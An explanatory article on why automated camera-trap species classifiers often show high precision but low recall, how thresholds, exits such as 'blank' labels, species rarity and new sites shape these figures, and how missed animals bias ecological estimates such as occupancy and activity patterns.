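# Low recall and high precision in automated species classifiers: why they miss animals and how this affects ecological estimates

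## How classifiers label camera-trap images and how their errors are counted

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes pictures at set times or when its sensor detects a warm moving body. Ecologists fix these cameras to trees and posts to find out which mammals and larger birds use an area. A large survey can produce millions of images, most of which may contain no animals. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes 225 cameras in Tanzania that took 1.2 million sets of pictures in three years. Only 322,653 of these sets contained an animal, and more than 28,000 registered volunteers sorted the pictures. Few projects can recruit that many volunteers, so many now use machine-learning models for at least the first round of sorting.

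Species classifiers can name a species that isn't in an image or miss one that is. At new sites, missed animals are often the larger problem. *An evaluation of platforms for processing camera-trap data using artificial intelligence* (Vélez, McShea and colleagues, 2022) tested three classifiers on images from outside their training data. The labels were reliable for some species, but the classifiers missed many of the animals.

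### From a passing badger to a row in a dataset

Suppose a badger walks past a camera at night. The sensor reacts to the difference in temperature between a moving surface and the background, and the camera takes a short burst of pictures. The number depends on the equipment. *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©* (Martin and DeWitt, 2025) reports a test in Ontario's managed forests with cameras that took five pictures per trigger. Most of the Serengeti cameras took three by day but only one at night because of the limits of the flash. A badger that fails to trip the sensor leaves no picture, so none of the error rates below include it.

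The images go first to a detector, a model that finds animals without naming the species. The usual choice is MegaDetector, which draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its most accurate version dates from July 2025, though researchers have studied the June 2022 version more. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards detections that score below it. In the format that Microsoft's *Output Format* documents, each image has a list of the detections that reached the threshold, which is 0.2 by default, and an image with an empty list counts as blank. A blank image may therefore still contain an animal.

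Martin and DeWitt illustrate the effect of a threshold with an image of two animals that scored 0.88 and 0.94. A threshold below 0.88 keeps both animals, one between the two scores keeps only the second, and one above 0.94 loses both. Vélez and colleagues caution that such scores do not measure uncertainty accurately, which makes them unreliable as probabilities. The scores also do not carry over well from one setting to another. To find 86% of the occupied images, Martin and DeWitt needed a threshold of 0.67 in summer but 0.16 in snow.

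A species classifier then assigns a species or broader group to what is in the box. Google's classifier, SpeciesNet, was trained on more than 65 million images and has 2,498 possible labels, including "blank" and groups such as the cat family. By default it classifies the part of the image inside the highest-scoring box. If there is no box, it classifies the full image, according to *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026). *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a detection stage to crop the images raised a combined accuracy score, averaged over species, by around 25%.

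The highest-scoring species does not automatically become the label. According to Google's *cameratrapai*, the public repository for SpeciesNet, the software combines the outputs of detector and classifier by a series of rules:

1. If the detector is highly confident of a person or vehicle, that is the label.
2. If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector has found little or nothing, the label is "blank". A "blank" score above 0.99 overrides the detector.
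3. If the top species does not occur in the country where the camera stood, the software moves up to a broader group that does.
4. If the species score is too low, the software moves up through genus, family, order and class until it reaches a group with a good enough score.
5. If no group qualifies but the detector is reasonably confident, the label is "animal".
6. Anything left over is "unknown".

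An earlier version of the fourth rule had a published threshold. Wildlife Insights (2020), the platform on which SpeciesNet first ran, showed a species name only when its score passed 65%, and otherwise added up the scores at the next level. If the classifier gave our badger 45% for badger and 25% for stone marten, neither name would appear. The label would instead be the weasel family, which includes both species and would score 70%. Google says it prefers a confident label for a broader group to a risky species name. This is sensible for someone who sorts the pictures by hand afterwards, because the family label narrows the search, but an ecologist who filters the finished table for "badger" will not get that row.

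### What ecologists do with the rows

Before analysis, ecologists usually group images into capture events, which are runs of pictures taken close together in time that they treat as one visit by an animal. The grouping rule varies. Swanson and colleagues counted each trigger as an event and set the cameras to wait at least a minute between triggers. Researchers in Ontario required a gap of at least 30 minutes before counting a new event with the same animal.

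The simplest measure to calculate is a relative abundance index, the number of capture events of a species per unit of camera time. For example, twelve badger events in 400 camera-days give an index of three per 100 camera-days. Using this index to compare badger numbers between two places assumes that a badger is equally likely to be recorded in both.

Occupancy is the probability that a species is present at, or uses, a site during a survey. To estimate it, ecologists split the survey into occasions, such as weeks, and note whether the species was recorded on each one. Sites with records on some occasions but not others help an occupancy model estimate the detection probability, which is the chance of recording the species on one occasion at a site where it is present. The model uses this probability to estimate how many of the sites without any records had the species.

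An activity pattern is the distribution of a species' records over 24 hours. Ecologists fit a curve to the times on the images to test, for instance, whether badgers come out later near villages. The curve's shape depends on the share of records in each hour, so the total number of records matters less than whether a larger share is missing at some hours than at others.

Labelled images can also be used to estimate species richness (the number of species at a site), which *Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images* lists alongside occupancy and activity.

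### The four outcomes

To score a model, researchers compare its labels with expert labels, identifications by trained people. For one species at a time, every image then falls into one of four groups. A true positive contains the species and has its label. A false positive has the label but does not contain the species. A false negative, or miss, contains the species but lacks the label. A true negative has neither the species nor the label. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers in the first three groups, the standard measures are:

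- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of images labelled with the species that do contain it.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of images containing the species that the system labels with it.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays low if either one is low.

Some papers, including *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI*, also use sensitivity, another name for recall, and specificity, the share of images without the species that the classifier does not label as that species. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity.

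In an invented example, a survey has 6,200 images, and 200 of them show a badger. The system labels 130 images "badger", and 124 of those labels are right.

| | Badger in the image | No badger |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "badger" | 124 | 6 |
| Not labelled "badger" | 76 | 5,994 |

Precision is 124/130, or 0.95. Recall is 124/200, or 0.62, and F1 is 0.75. Accuracy, the share of all 6,200 images that the system correctly labels as badger or not badger, is 0.987. Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure for rare species, because software that never labelled an image "badger" would still score 0.968.

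Of the 76 missed badger images, the system labelled 40 blank, 26 only "mammal", and 10 as another species. Each of those 10 errors removes a badger record and adds a false record of another species. The 26 badgers labelled "mammal" are easy to recover by having a person check the images with that label, which would raise recall to 0.75. The 40 labelled blank are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of pictures of an empty path.

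If a classifier labels a badger "mammal", the label counts as a miss when scoring badgers but as correct when scoring mammals. Vélez and colleagues scored their models at five levels from species to class, and F1 was typically higher for broader groups.

### Moving the threshold

The figures of 0.95 and 0.62 describe the system at one setting. Suppose that setting was a classifier threshold of 0.65, and the user now tries a lower and a higher one (the counts are again invented):

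| Threshold | Labelled "badger" | Of these, right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 160 | 142 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.65 | 130 | 124 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 94 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. Vélez and colleagues drew such curves for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.99. Raising the threshold can never increase recall, because it only removes labels. It usually increases precision, but can lower it if some wrong labels have very high scores, because the stricter threshold then removes correct labels first.

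In the badger example, the curve also reaches a recall of at most 0.75, because lowering the classifier's threshold can only relabel the 26 "mammal" images as badgers. It cannot recover the 10 images in which another species had the top score, or the 40 blanks. Recovering the blanks would require changing the detector's threshold or the rule for blanks, which would also cause more false detections of stumps and foliage.

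No single confidence threshold is right for every study. Microsoft's documentation gives 0.15 to 0.3 as the usual range for MegaDetector, while *A Machine Learning Application to Camera‐Traps* uses 0.8 to limit false positives in images with wind-blown vegetation. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the difficulty of choosing a threshold as a problem that needs new methods. Two studies that report MegaDetector's recall may therefore have measured it at quite different thresholds.

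### Why an overall gap needs an exit

A classifier can have high precision and low recall for any single species, but this is harder to get for all species together. Suppose every image shows exactly one species from a list, and the model must give every image exactly one label from the same list. If it labels a badger "fox", that is a false negative for badger and a false positive for fox. Every error is counted once as each, so across all species, total false positives equal total false negatives. Precision and recall calculated from those totals are therefore equal.

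Take 100 images of badgers and 100 of foxes. The model labels 30 of the badgers "fox" and 2 of the foxes "badger". Badger has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.70, which looks like the familiar pattern. Fox has the reverse, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.98. Over all 200 images both measures are 0.84. (Averaging the two species' scores instead of pooling the images gives 0.87 for precision and 0.84 for recall, so a table of species averages can show a modest gap even under a closed list.)

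For a real overall gap, animals need a way out of the species list. "Blank", "unknown" and broader groups all provide one. Write M for the number of images in which the model mistakes one listed species for another, E for the animal images that leave by an exit, and B for images with no listed species that nevertheless get a species name, such as a stump labelled "badger". Then

total false negatives = M + E

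total false positives = M + B

The mix-ups cancel out, so overall precision exceeds overall recall exactly when E is larger than B. In the badger example, 66 of the 76 misses were exits, with 40 labelled as blanks and 26 as mammals. The pattern reverses if a site has many stumps or many unlisted species and the model labels them as listed species.

*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the images with animals in test projects held out of training. It gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so about 78% of animals got the right species name (0.83 × 0.945). SpeciesNet labeled very few animal images as blank, so nearly all of the gap between 94.5% and 78% comes from animals it identified only to a broader group.

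The Serengeti website offered volunteers a choice of 48 species and groups, plus a "nothing here" button, but no "I don't know" button, because volunteers had overused it in an earlier trial. Some who were unsure pressed "nothing here" instead. Experts reviewed 4,149 of the image sets and judged 30 impossible to identify. Swanson and colleagues had to count these as errors because volunteers had no way to give the right answer on the website.

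### Precision depends on how common the species is

Recall is calculated only from images that contain the species. Precision also depends on how many images do not, since those are the source of false positives. If p is the share of images with the species, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In the badger survey, the system put a false badger label on 6 of the 6,000 images without a badger, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the same system had the same recall and false-alarm rate at a site where 1% of images show a badger, then out of 100,000 images it would correctly label 620 of the 1,000 with a badger and falsely label 99 of the 99,000 without one. Its precision would be 620/719, or 0.86. At the same rates, if only 0.1% of images showed a badger, there would be 62 correct labels and 100 false ones, and precision would drop to 0.38.

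Precision measured on a balanced test set, with similar numbers of images for each species, may not hold in a real survey, which may have a thousand images of deer or bare ground for each one of a rare carnivore. Precision depends on the place as well as the model, and it is most likely to be low for the rarest species, which are often the ones a survey is meant to study.

### Images and events

Ecologists mostly analyse events, and an event needs only one correctly labelled image to enter the data. *Animal Scanner*, a program for sorting out empty frames, applies this rule to its own output: a sequence counts as "animal" if there is a detected animal in it. Recall per event can then be much higher than recall per image. If a badger appears in three images, and the system finds it in each with a probability of 0.62 independently of the others, the chance of missing all three is 0.38 × 0.38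 × 0.38, or 0.055. Event-level recall is 0.945. (False alarms add up in the same way, from 0.1% per image to 0.3% per event.)

The images in a burst are unlikely to be independent, however, because three pictures taken within seconds show the same badger at about the same distance in the same light. Suppose that 60% of visits are close to the camera, with a recall of 0.9 per image, and 40% are at the edge of the flash, with a recall of 0.2. The average recall per image is still 0.62, but the system finds 99.9% of the near visits and only 49% of the far ones, so event-level recall is 0.79. If the system always detected the animal in either every image of a burst or none, event-level recall would be 0.62.

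The Ontario data show both effects. At a threshold of 0.67, MegaDetector missed 1,742 of 12,530 images of an animal or person, about 14%. Martin and DeWitt then kept every image taken within 15 minutes of a detection for a person to review, which reduced the misses to 104 images from 23 events. So in most visits, at least one image scored above the threshold. But if each image had an independent 14% chance of being missed, all five images in a burst would be missed only about once in 19,000 bursts, and 12,530 images make only about 2,500 such bursts. Losing 23 events is therefore far more than chance would produce. The lost events averaged four or five images each, so they were mostly whole bursts. Martin and DeWitt also noted that scores within an event tend to be consistent.

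Calculating an event-level figure from an image-level one thus requires knowing how the misses cluster. The event-level figure also depends on how an event is defined. A 30-minute rule gives the classifier many more chances to find a badger digging for worms than a rule that starts a new event with each trigger.

### Finding the misses

Precision is easy to measure because someone only has to check the images that were given a label, such as the 130 labelled "badger", of which 6 are wrong. This check doesn't measure recall, because all 76 missed badger images are among the 6,070 that the system did not label "badger". A project that deletes its blanks without looking at them can report excellent precision for years without knowing how many of the deleted images contained animals.

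The remedy is to check a random sample of the rejected images, but the sample has to be large. Of 300 rejected images, about 4 would show a badger. Scaling up gives an estimate of 81 misses, which is close to the truth, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 200, so recall could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.85. Checking the whole of the small "mammal" pile and spending the remaining effort on blanks is more efficient, as is drawing separate samples from different parts of the data. The study that set MegaDetector at 0.8 checked a stratified random subset of this kind. MegaDetector's developers offer new users a more informal check, a page of sample results to scan for missed animals.

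These counts assume that the expert labels are correct, as Martin and DeWitt stated outright for their staff's labels. Errors in the labels can make a model's scores too low or too high. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) describes bursts in which every frame has the same species label although the animal appears in only one or two. A detector that correctly finds nothing in the other frames gets a false negative for each, so its recall looks worse than it is. Precision looks worse than it is when the model detects animals that the experts overlooked, because those detections count as false positives. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), 854 of 904 false positives were detections where the annotators had drawn no box, and many of these were animals or parts of animals. But if the expert and the model both overlook the only animal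 in an image, the image counts as a true negative, and recall looks better than it is.

Experts also disagree over species that look alike. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, showed images of bobcats and Canada lynx to 27 biologists. For 39% of the images, some answered "bobcat" and others "lynx", and when the biologists saw one set again ten weeks later, they changed some of their answers. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Thornton, King and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, objected that even non-experts identify similar species consistently when they have some training and several images of each animal. The objection is fair for surveys that take bursts of images, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Small mammals may be harder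 still. *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* cites a test in which experts correctly identified only 44.5% of small and medium-sized mammals where similar species lived side by side. Some of a model's apparent errors on chipmunks or small antelopes may therefore be mistakes by the people who labelled the images, though this is hardly a problem for distinctive animals such as badgers.

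## Tests of classifiers at new sites

Classifiers usually score lower on images from new sites than on images from the cameras that supplied their training data. Ecologists who download a ready-made model are nearly always working at a new site, so tests on images from new sites are the best guide to what the model will miss. In many of these tests, precision is high and recall is low, but the gap varies greatly between species and models, and in some tests precision is lower than recall.

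### Four datasets from four continents

Vélez and colleagues documented the pattern in 2022 using about 160,000 images from Montana, Colombia, Asia and the Kgalagadi in southern Africa. Conservation AI, a web service from Liverpool John Moores University, had suitable models only for the African and North American images. MLWIC2, a package for the statistical language R, could identify 58 North American species. The model behind Wildlife Insights covered about 1,000 species worldwide.

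Precision for a species sometimes exceeded 0.90, but recall was below 0.70 on nearly all the datasets. Many animals got a correct label at a broader level, such as genus or family. In Colombia, the published precision–recall curves for Wildlife Insights cover only three species (horse, puma and collared peccary), but 13 genera and 16 families. Tapirs and agoutis, for example, appear as genera but not as species. Wildlife Insights performed much better on ostriches in the Kgalagadi, with an F1 of 0.99.

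Some of the low recall was unavoidable because most of the African and Asian animals were not on the list of animals MLWIC2 can identify. Ecologists would have little reason to use it in those regions, and its results there are weak evidence of how well it works at a new site in North America.

Vélez and colleagues also tested how well MegaDetector and a second MLWIC2 model separate images with animals from blanks. They left out Montana, where the dataset had no blanks. At a threshold of 0.65 the results were:

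| Dataset | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kgalagadi | MegaDetector | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Kgalagadi | MLWIC2 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Colombia | MegaDetector | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Colombia | MLWIC2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Asia | MegaDetector | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Asia | MLWIC2 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

MegaDetector had the same F1 in Asia and the Kgalagadi, but its recall was lower in Asia and its precision was lower in the Kgalagadi. For every 1,000 sequences with an animal, it missed 220 in Asia and raised about 8 false alarms. In the Kgalagadi, it missed 70 and raised about 200 false alarms.

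Newer versions have since replaced the models in this test. Vélez and colleagues used MegaDetector version 4.1 and mentioned a version 5 with extra training data for rodents, reptiles and small birds. They also set the confidence threshold at 0.65, well above the usual range for MegaDetector, and the model would have missed fewer animals at a lower threshold. The recall of 0.78 in Asia is therefore a poor guide to how many animals a current user would miss.

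### Animals left without a species name

Some current models have the same problem. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested Conservation AI's UK Mammals model on 234 records of hedgehogs, foxes and badgers. The images came from a Chester Zoo project in which volunteers put cameras in their gardens. The team then retrained the model with 2,341 more images and tested it again on the same 234 records.

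| Species (records) | Threshold | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog (177) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Hedgehog (177) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Fox (49) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Fox (49) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Badger (8) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Badger (8) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

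Every hedgehog label was correct, but at a confidence threshold of 0.65 the original model labelled only a fifth of the hedgehogs. Retraining more than doubled that share, though the model still missed over half of them. Raising the threshold to 0.95 made the model miss more hedgehogs without improving precision, which was already 100%.

Most of the hedgehogs that the retrained model missed had no label. At a threshold of 0.85, the model correctly labelled 38% of all hedgehogs and detected nothing for 60%, which leaves about 2% labelled as another species. A person checking the fox and badger labels would therefore recover almost none of the missed hedgehogs.

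The recall figures are more informative than the precision of 1.00. The counts for the three species add up to 234, so the test had no empty lawns, cats or rats for the model to mislabel as hedgehogs. The precision figure therefore shows only that the model did not label foxes or badgers as hedgehogs, which is much easier than avoiding false detections in a real garden survey. The badger figures are based on eight records, so one record changes recall by 12.5 percentage points. Before retraining, the model found six of the eight at a threshold of 0.65, but its precision of 0.33 implies that it also labelled about 12 hedgehogs or foxes as badgers.

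Birch and Morris's figures show that SpeciesNet rarely missed an animal altogether and gave about 78% of them the right species name, but they pool all species. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies, includes results by species from a test of MegaDetector and SpeciesNet on about 3.8 million images from 1,227 cameras in three regions. Without human review, recall was above 0.80 for most species. This is a clear improvement on the 2022 results, even allowing for the different sites and animals.

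Results at a single site can be much worse than a global average. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2027) cites an earlier comparison on videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda, in which the team's own classifier for African forests, DeepForestVision, beat SpeciesNet by 37.7% in accuracy. SpeciesNet handles only photographs, so the team had to adapt it to video for the comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

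### Animals that get another species' name

DeepForestVisionV2, which followed in 2026, has 61 animal labels in place of the coarser list in the first version. Magaldi and colleagues first tested the classifier alone, on cropped pictures of animals from cameras that they had kept out of training. Accuracy was 0.86 overall, with large differences between animals:

| Label | Training images | Precision | Recall |
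|---|---|---|---|
| Side-striped jackal | 6,560 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Sitatunga (a marsh antelope) | 2,579 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| African golden cat | 9,816 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gorilla | 24,099 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| African buffalo | 207,162 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Red duiker (a small antelope) | 633,121 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Precision is higher than recall for 33 of the 61 labels, lower for 25 and equal for three. This near balance is typical of models that choose from a closed list of labels, because a missed jackal, for example, nearly always becomes a false record of something else.

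The classifier tends to assign these extra animals to the labels with the most training images. Eight of the nine labels with more than 100,000 training images have higher recall than precision, while eight of the 13 labels with fewer than 2,000 have higher precision than recall. A survey of rare forest animals would therefore get reliable labels but miss many animals, whereas a survey of red duikers would miss fewer animals but get less reliable labels.

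These precision figures would change in a real forest, because Magaldi and colleagues capped the number of test crops from common animals. Where red duikers outnumber jackals by hundreds to one, precision would probably rise above 76% for red duikers and fall below 98% for jackals.

The team also ran the complete system, including the detector, on 19,061 videos from Kibale. Accuracy was 0.89 in the forest interior, 0.86 at the park edge and 0.72 on riverbanks. Average recall across species was 0.77 in the interior and 0.71 on riverbanks, while average F1 was lower, at 0.73 and 0.59. Since F1 lies between precision and recall, false labels must have lowered these two averages more than misses did. The videos were new to the model, but 165,942 of its training videos came from the same Ugandan project, so the test is better evidence of how the system performs on new footage than of how it performs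 in a new region.

### General-purpose models

Some conservation groups now ask general-purpose AI models to identify their pictures. Kyoseva (2026) reports in *New study maps where AI species identification fails* that one Colombian group gave ChatGPT a camera-trap sequence of a small mammal and told it where the animal lived. The model suggested a relative of the raccoon that is not known to live in Colombia. An expert identified the animal as a marsupial.

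The mistake led Paez Salamanca (2026) to run a larger test, reported in *Is conservation AI ready?*. It used 2,000 photographs each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles, all from iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify pictures of wildlife. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer the company's newest model, had to name the family, genus and species in each of the 10,000 photographs. It got the species right in 948 (9.5%). Its species accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals and under 5% for the other groups.

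This was a harder task than most camera-trap surveys. The sample covered 1,690 species, and an obscure genus was as likely to be selected as a familiar one in the same order. Most of the photographs were also unlike camera-trap images, so the result cannot be compared with the scores for hedgehogs or jackals.

The model could not leave an answer blank, so its overall precision and recall are necessarily equal, at 9.5%. It rated only 154 of its 10,000 answers as high confidence, so if users had accepted only those, recall could not have exceeded about 1.5%.

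Paez Salamanca also found that accuracy rose with the number of public photographs of a species, and tests with Claude and Gemini showed similar patterns. The fitted estimates are less convincing than the raw counts. They put accuracy at 41% for mammals with few photographs, which is hard to reconcile with 17.2% for all mammals, since accuracy should be higher for mammals with more photographs.

One study in Alsini's review applied a general-purpose model directly to camera-trap images. Precision was almost perfect, but recall was as low as 0.07 to 0.20, the most extreme case of this pattern in the review. The researchers used a specialised detector to recognise animals instead.

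### How much performance falls

Of the 201 studies that Alsini reviewed, 124 (62%) tested a model beyond its training data in some way. Only 100 of these, about half of all the studies reviewed, tested on whole new sites or a different dataset. For another 15, the strongest test used later images from the same places, and nine held out cameras within a site. Of the remaining studies, 61 relied on a random split of the same material, and 16 had no numerical test of this kind. The share of studies that test beyond the training data has not risen since 2020.

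The measured losses run from about six to nearly seventy percentage points:

| Model | Familiar data | New data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global classifier tuned to 15 species in tropical Australia | 96.4 | 90.9 | Average F1 |
| European classifier with 88 labels, German site | 97.9 | 90.4 | Mean average precision |
| Same European classifier, Polish site | 97.9 | 82.8 | Mean average precision |
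| Six model designs, 36 locations | 95.6 | 68.7 | Accuracy |
| Detector and classifier moved from forest to dry heathland | 96 | 47 | Accuracy |
| Vision–language model moved from African to American images | 84.8 | 16.2 | Study's own score |

(Mean average precision summarises the whole precision–recall curve, averaged over labels.)

Both ends of this range come from unusual cases. The smallest loss was for a global model that researchers had already adapted with local pictures, and the largest was for a model tested on animals from another continent. The familiar and new datasets can also differ in their mix of species, so the change of place may not explain the whole loss. Alsini did not average the results, which is sensible because the measures differ so much.

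Most of these results are single scores, such as accuracy or F1, which can fall because of misses, false labels or both. The review is therefore strong evidence that models do worse at new sites, but weaker evidence that recall suffers more than precision. Its coverage is also limited because Alsini searched one database, included only journal articles and was the sole reviewer, with AI assistance for the first round of screening.

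### When precision is the lower figure

In three of the six 2022 results for finding animals, recall was higher than precision. The worst case was MLWIC2 in the Kgalagadi. It found 85% of the sequences with animals, but only 38% of its "animal" labels were right. It produced nearly 1,400 false alarms for every 1,000 sequences with an animal. A project using this model would miss fairly few animals but spend most of its checking time on empty pictures.

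Species classifiers can also have higher recall than precision in live use. In one trial in Alsini's review, 27 cameras sent pictures from a 400 km² reserve for ten months. Recall was 96% and precision 87% over 12 groups of animals, but precision was only about 54% for lions and 59% for cheetahs. The scheme paid one penny per detection, so each false lion detection cost a penny.

Another system monitored birds at eight feeders in Britain and the Netherlands for two years. It had a recall of 89% and an average precision of 75%, though precision fell to 35% for jays. If a bird's species was not on the system's list, the system labelled it as the closest listed species.

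Goats caused a similar problem in Uganda. The first DeepForestVision had no goat label, and in a test of alarms for crop-raiding primates at the park edge, 11 of 50 goat videos set off a false alarm. DeepForestVisionV2 has a goat label and raised no false alarms, but it missed five of the 96 primate videos, while the older version missed three. Precision rose from 0.89 to 1.00, and recall fell from 0.97 to 0.95.

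### Models that transfer well

Classifiers do not always perform much worse at new sites. Alsini found that the models that still performed well had all been trained on images from many places. In the heathland test, the model trained at one forest site did no better than chance, while MegaDetector had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98 at the same cameras. A European classifier with 26 labels correctly classified 93.6% of 213,059 images from unfamiliar sites, compared with 97.3% of its validation data.

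*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports that DeepFaune-SSA, a regional model for sub-Saharan Africa, named the right species in 90.1% of 27,678 images from datasets outside its training data. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 91% across desert, savanna and woodland. The detector missed the animal in only 1.6% of images, so most of the other 8.3% that the model got wrong must be naming errors. Overlooked animals therefore lower this model's recall only slightly.

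Broad training helps less when the pictures are unusual. At two lakes where cameras took pictures at fixed intervals, MegaDetector found 54.6% of the images with birds at a threshold of 0.1, and only 2.5% of its detections were correct. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 8.9% of the bird images. The researchers went back to checking every image by hand. In a similar test on snakes in the Everglades, recall was 17.1% and precision was 0.6%.

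### Rare species, events and estimates

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still perform poorly on the species that a survey is about. The European classifier with 93.6% accuracy found only 67% of squirrels. Its precision was 0.69 for wolves and 0.45 for ibex, so more than half of the ibex labels were wrong. DeepForestVisionV2 had an overall accuracy of 0.86, but its recall for honey badgers was 0.33 and its precision was 0.58.

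Giving every species equal weight in the average helps only partly. Suppose a survey has 9,800 images of deer and 200 of lynx, and a model correctly labels 96% of the deer and 30% of the lynx. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%. Its average recall over the two species is 63%, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but readers need the separate figure for lynx to see which species has the low recall.

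Measured accuracy also depends on the unit being scored. The European classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6% per image to 96.7% per sequence. A classifier in the Chernobyl exclusion zone had an image-level accuracy of 81.3% at the cameras used for training and testing. At 12 other cameras, it got both the species and the number of animals right in only 50.9% of events. The difference between these two figures reflects both the new cameras and the stricter scoring.

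Two classifiers with the same recall can produce different errors in an ecological estimate, even when recall is reported separately for each species and event. Suppose badgers visit ten sites equally often, and both classifiers have a recall of 0.60. One misses 40% of the visits at every site, so with enough visits it still records badgers at all ten. The other detects every visit at six sites and none at the other four, so its results show badgers at only six sites.

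## Why classifiers miss animals

The reason a classifier misses animals affects whether it loses scattered visits or every visit at certain sites. An animal can be missed at the camera's sensor, the detector, the species classifier, or the final rules that turn scores into labels. These causes often occur together, since a small animal far from the camera causes difficulty at every step. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tests that change one thing at a time.

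### Animals the camera never photographs

The sensor in most camera traps reacts to differences in temperature, so a frog or lizard as warm as the ground can pass without triggering it. Alsini describes a trial in semi-arid heathland that paired commercial cameras with custom ones that filmed the ground continuously. The custom cameras recorded frogs, small reptiles, spiders and scorpions, while the commercial cameras recorded none. However, seven of the 36 custom cameras never worked, and 22 stopped after 66 video segments.

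Cameras also miss warm-blooded animals when they break down. On Santa Cruz Island in California, cameras that stored their pictures on memory cards were not working for 10% of camera-days, compared with 4% for the radio-linked network that replaced them.

A classifier cannot identify an animal that the camera did not photograph. Cameras set to take pictures at fixed intervals do not rely on a sensor to trigger them, but they record whatever is in view, including distant animals that a detector may not find.

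### Animals the detector takes for background

Leorna and Brinkman tested MegaDetector on 6,224 motion-triggered and time-lapse images from 20 sites in the Arctic tundra. According to Alsini, MegaDetector correctly labelled about 95% of the motion-triggered images but only 56–62% of the time-lapse ones. It found no animal smaller than 60 pixels or farther away than 222 metres. Human reviewers found animals as small as four pixels and as far away as 2,551 metres.

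Classifiers miss animals partly because the software shrinks pictures before analysing them. Version 5 of MegaDetector resizes images to 1,280 pixels wide by default, so a fox that is 60 pixels long in a photograph 3,840 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels long. In *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, Burkard, Francazi and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking on a classifier for grey herons at Swiss streams. Doubling the width and height of the input, from 448 to 896 pixels, raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.91 with all other settings unchanged.

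Size also mattered for the snakes in the Everglades. Manual review had a recall of 96.2% per image, far above MegaDetector's. When the researchers compared detections rather than single images, MegaDetector matched manual review for species longer than 66 cm. It missed most of the smaller snakes.

A detector can also fail because the camera's position differs from those in its training data. One system that identifies bats in images from their winter roosts was 96.7–98.2% accurate at new sites where the camera was within three metres of the bats and at an angle below 45 degrees, as in the training data. At sites with other camera positions, accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 90.8%, and the detector's F1 was 0.38 at the worst site.

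Some animals are harder to detect in night pictures. *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests*, an article by the DeepForestVision team in The Applied Ecologist, gives small, fast animals at night, such as rodents, as a typical case of detector failure. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* also lists day or night lighting among the conditions that affect classification.

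People also miss animals in difficult pictures. In *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches*, Egna, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) found that volunteers' false "empty" answers were more common in open grassland (27%) than in woodland (10%). *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) reports that in Idaho, an early version of MegaDetector found animals in dark images that reviewers would have missed without brightening them.

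### Learning the scenery instead of the animal

A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, so a model may learn to associate that background with a species. If most of the zebras in the training data stood at one waterhole, the model can identify them correctly by recognising the waterhole. A zebra somewhere else lacks that cue, so its score may fall below the threshold. Similarly, if a path was empty in nearly every training picture, the model may learn to label pictures of such paths as blank, even when they contain an animal.

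*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) noted that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had reported results for locations absent from the training data, so nobody could tell how much of their accuracy came from the background. Researchers have since tested this by cropping images to the animal, which removes most of the background.

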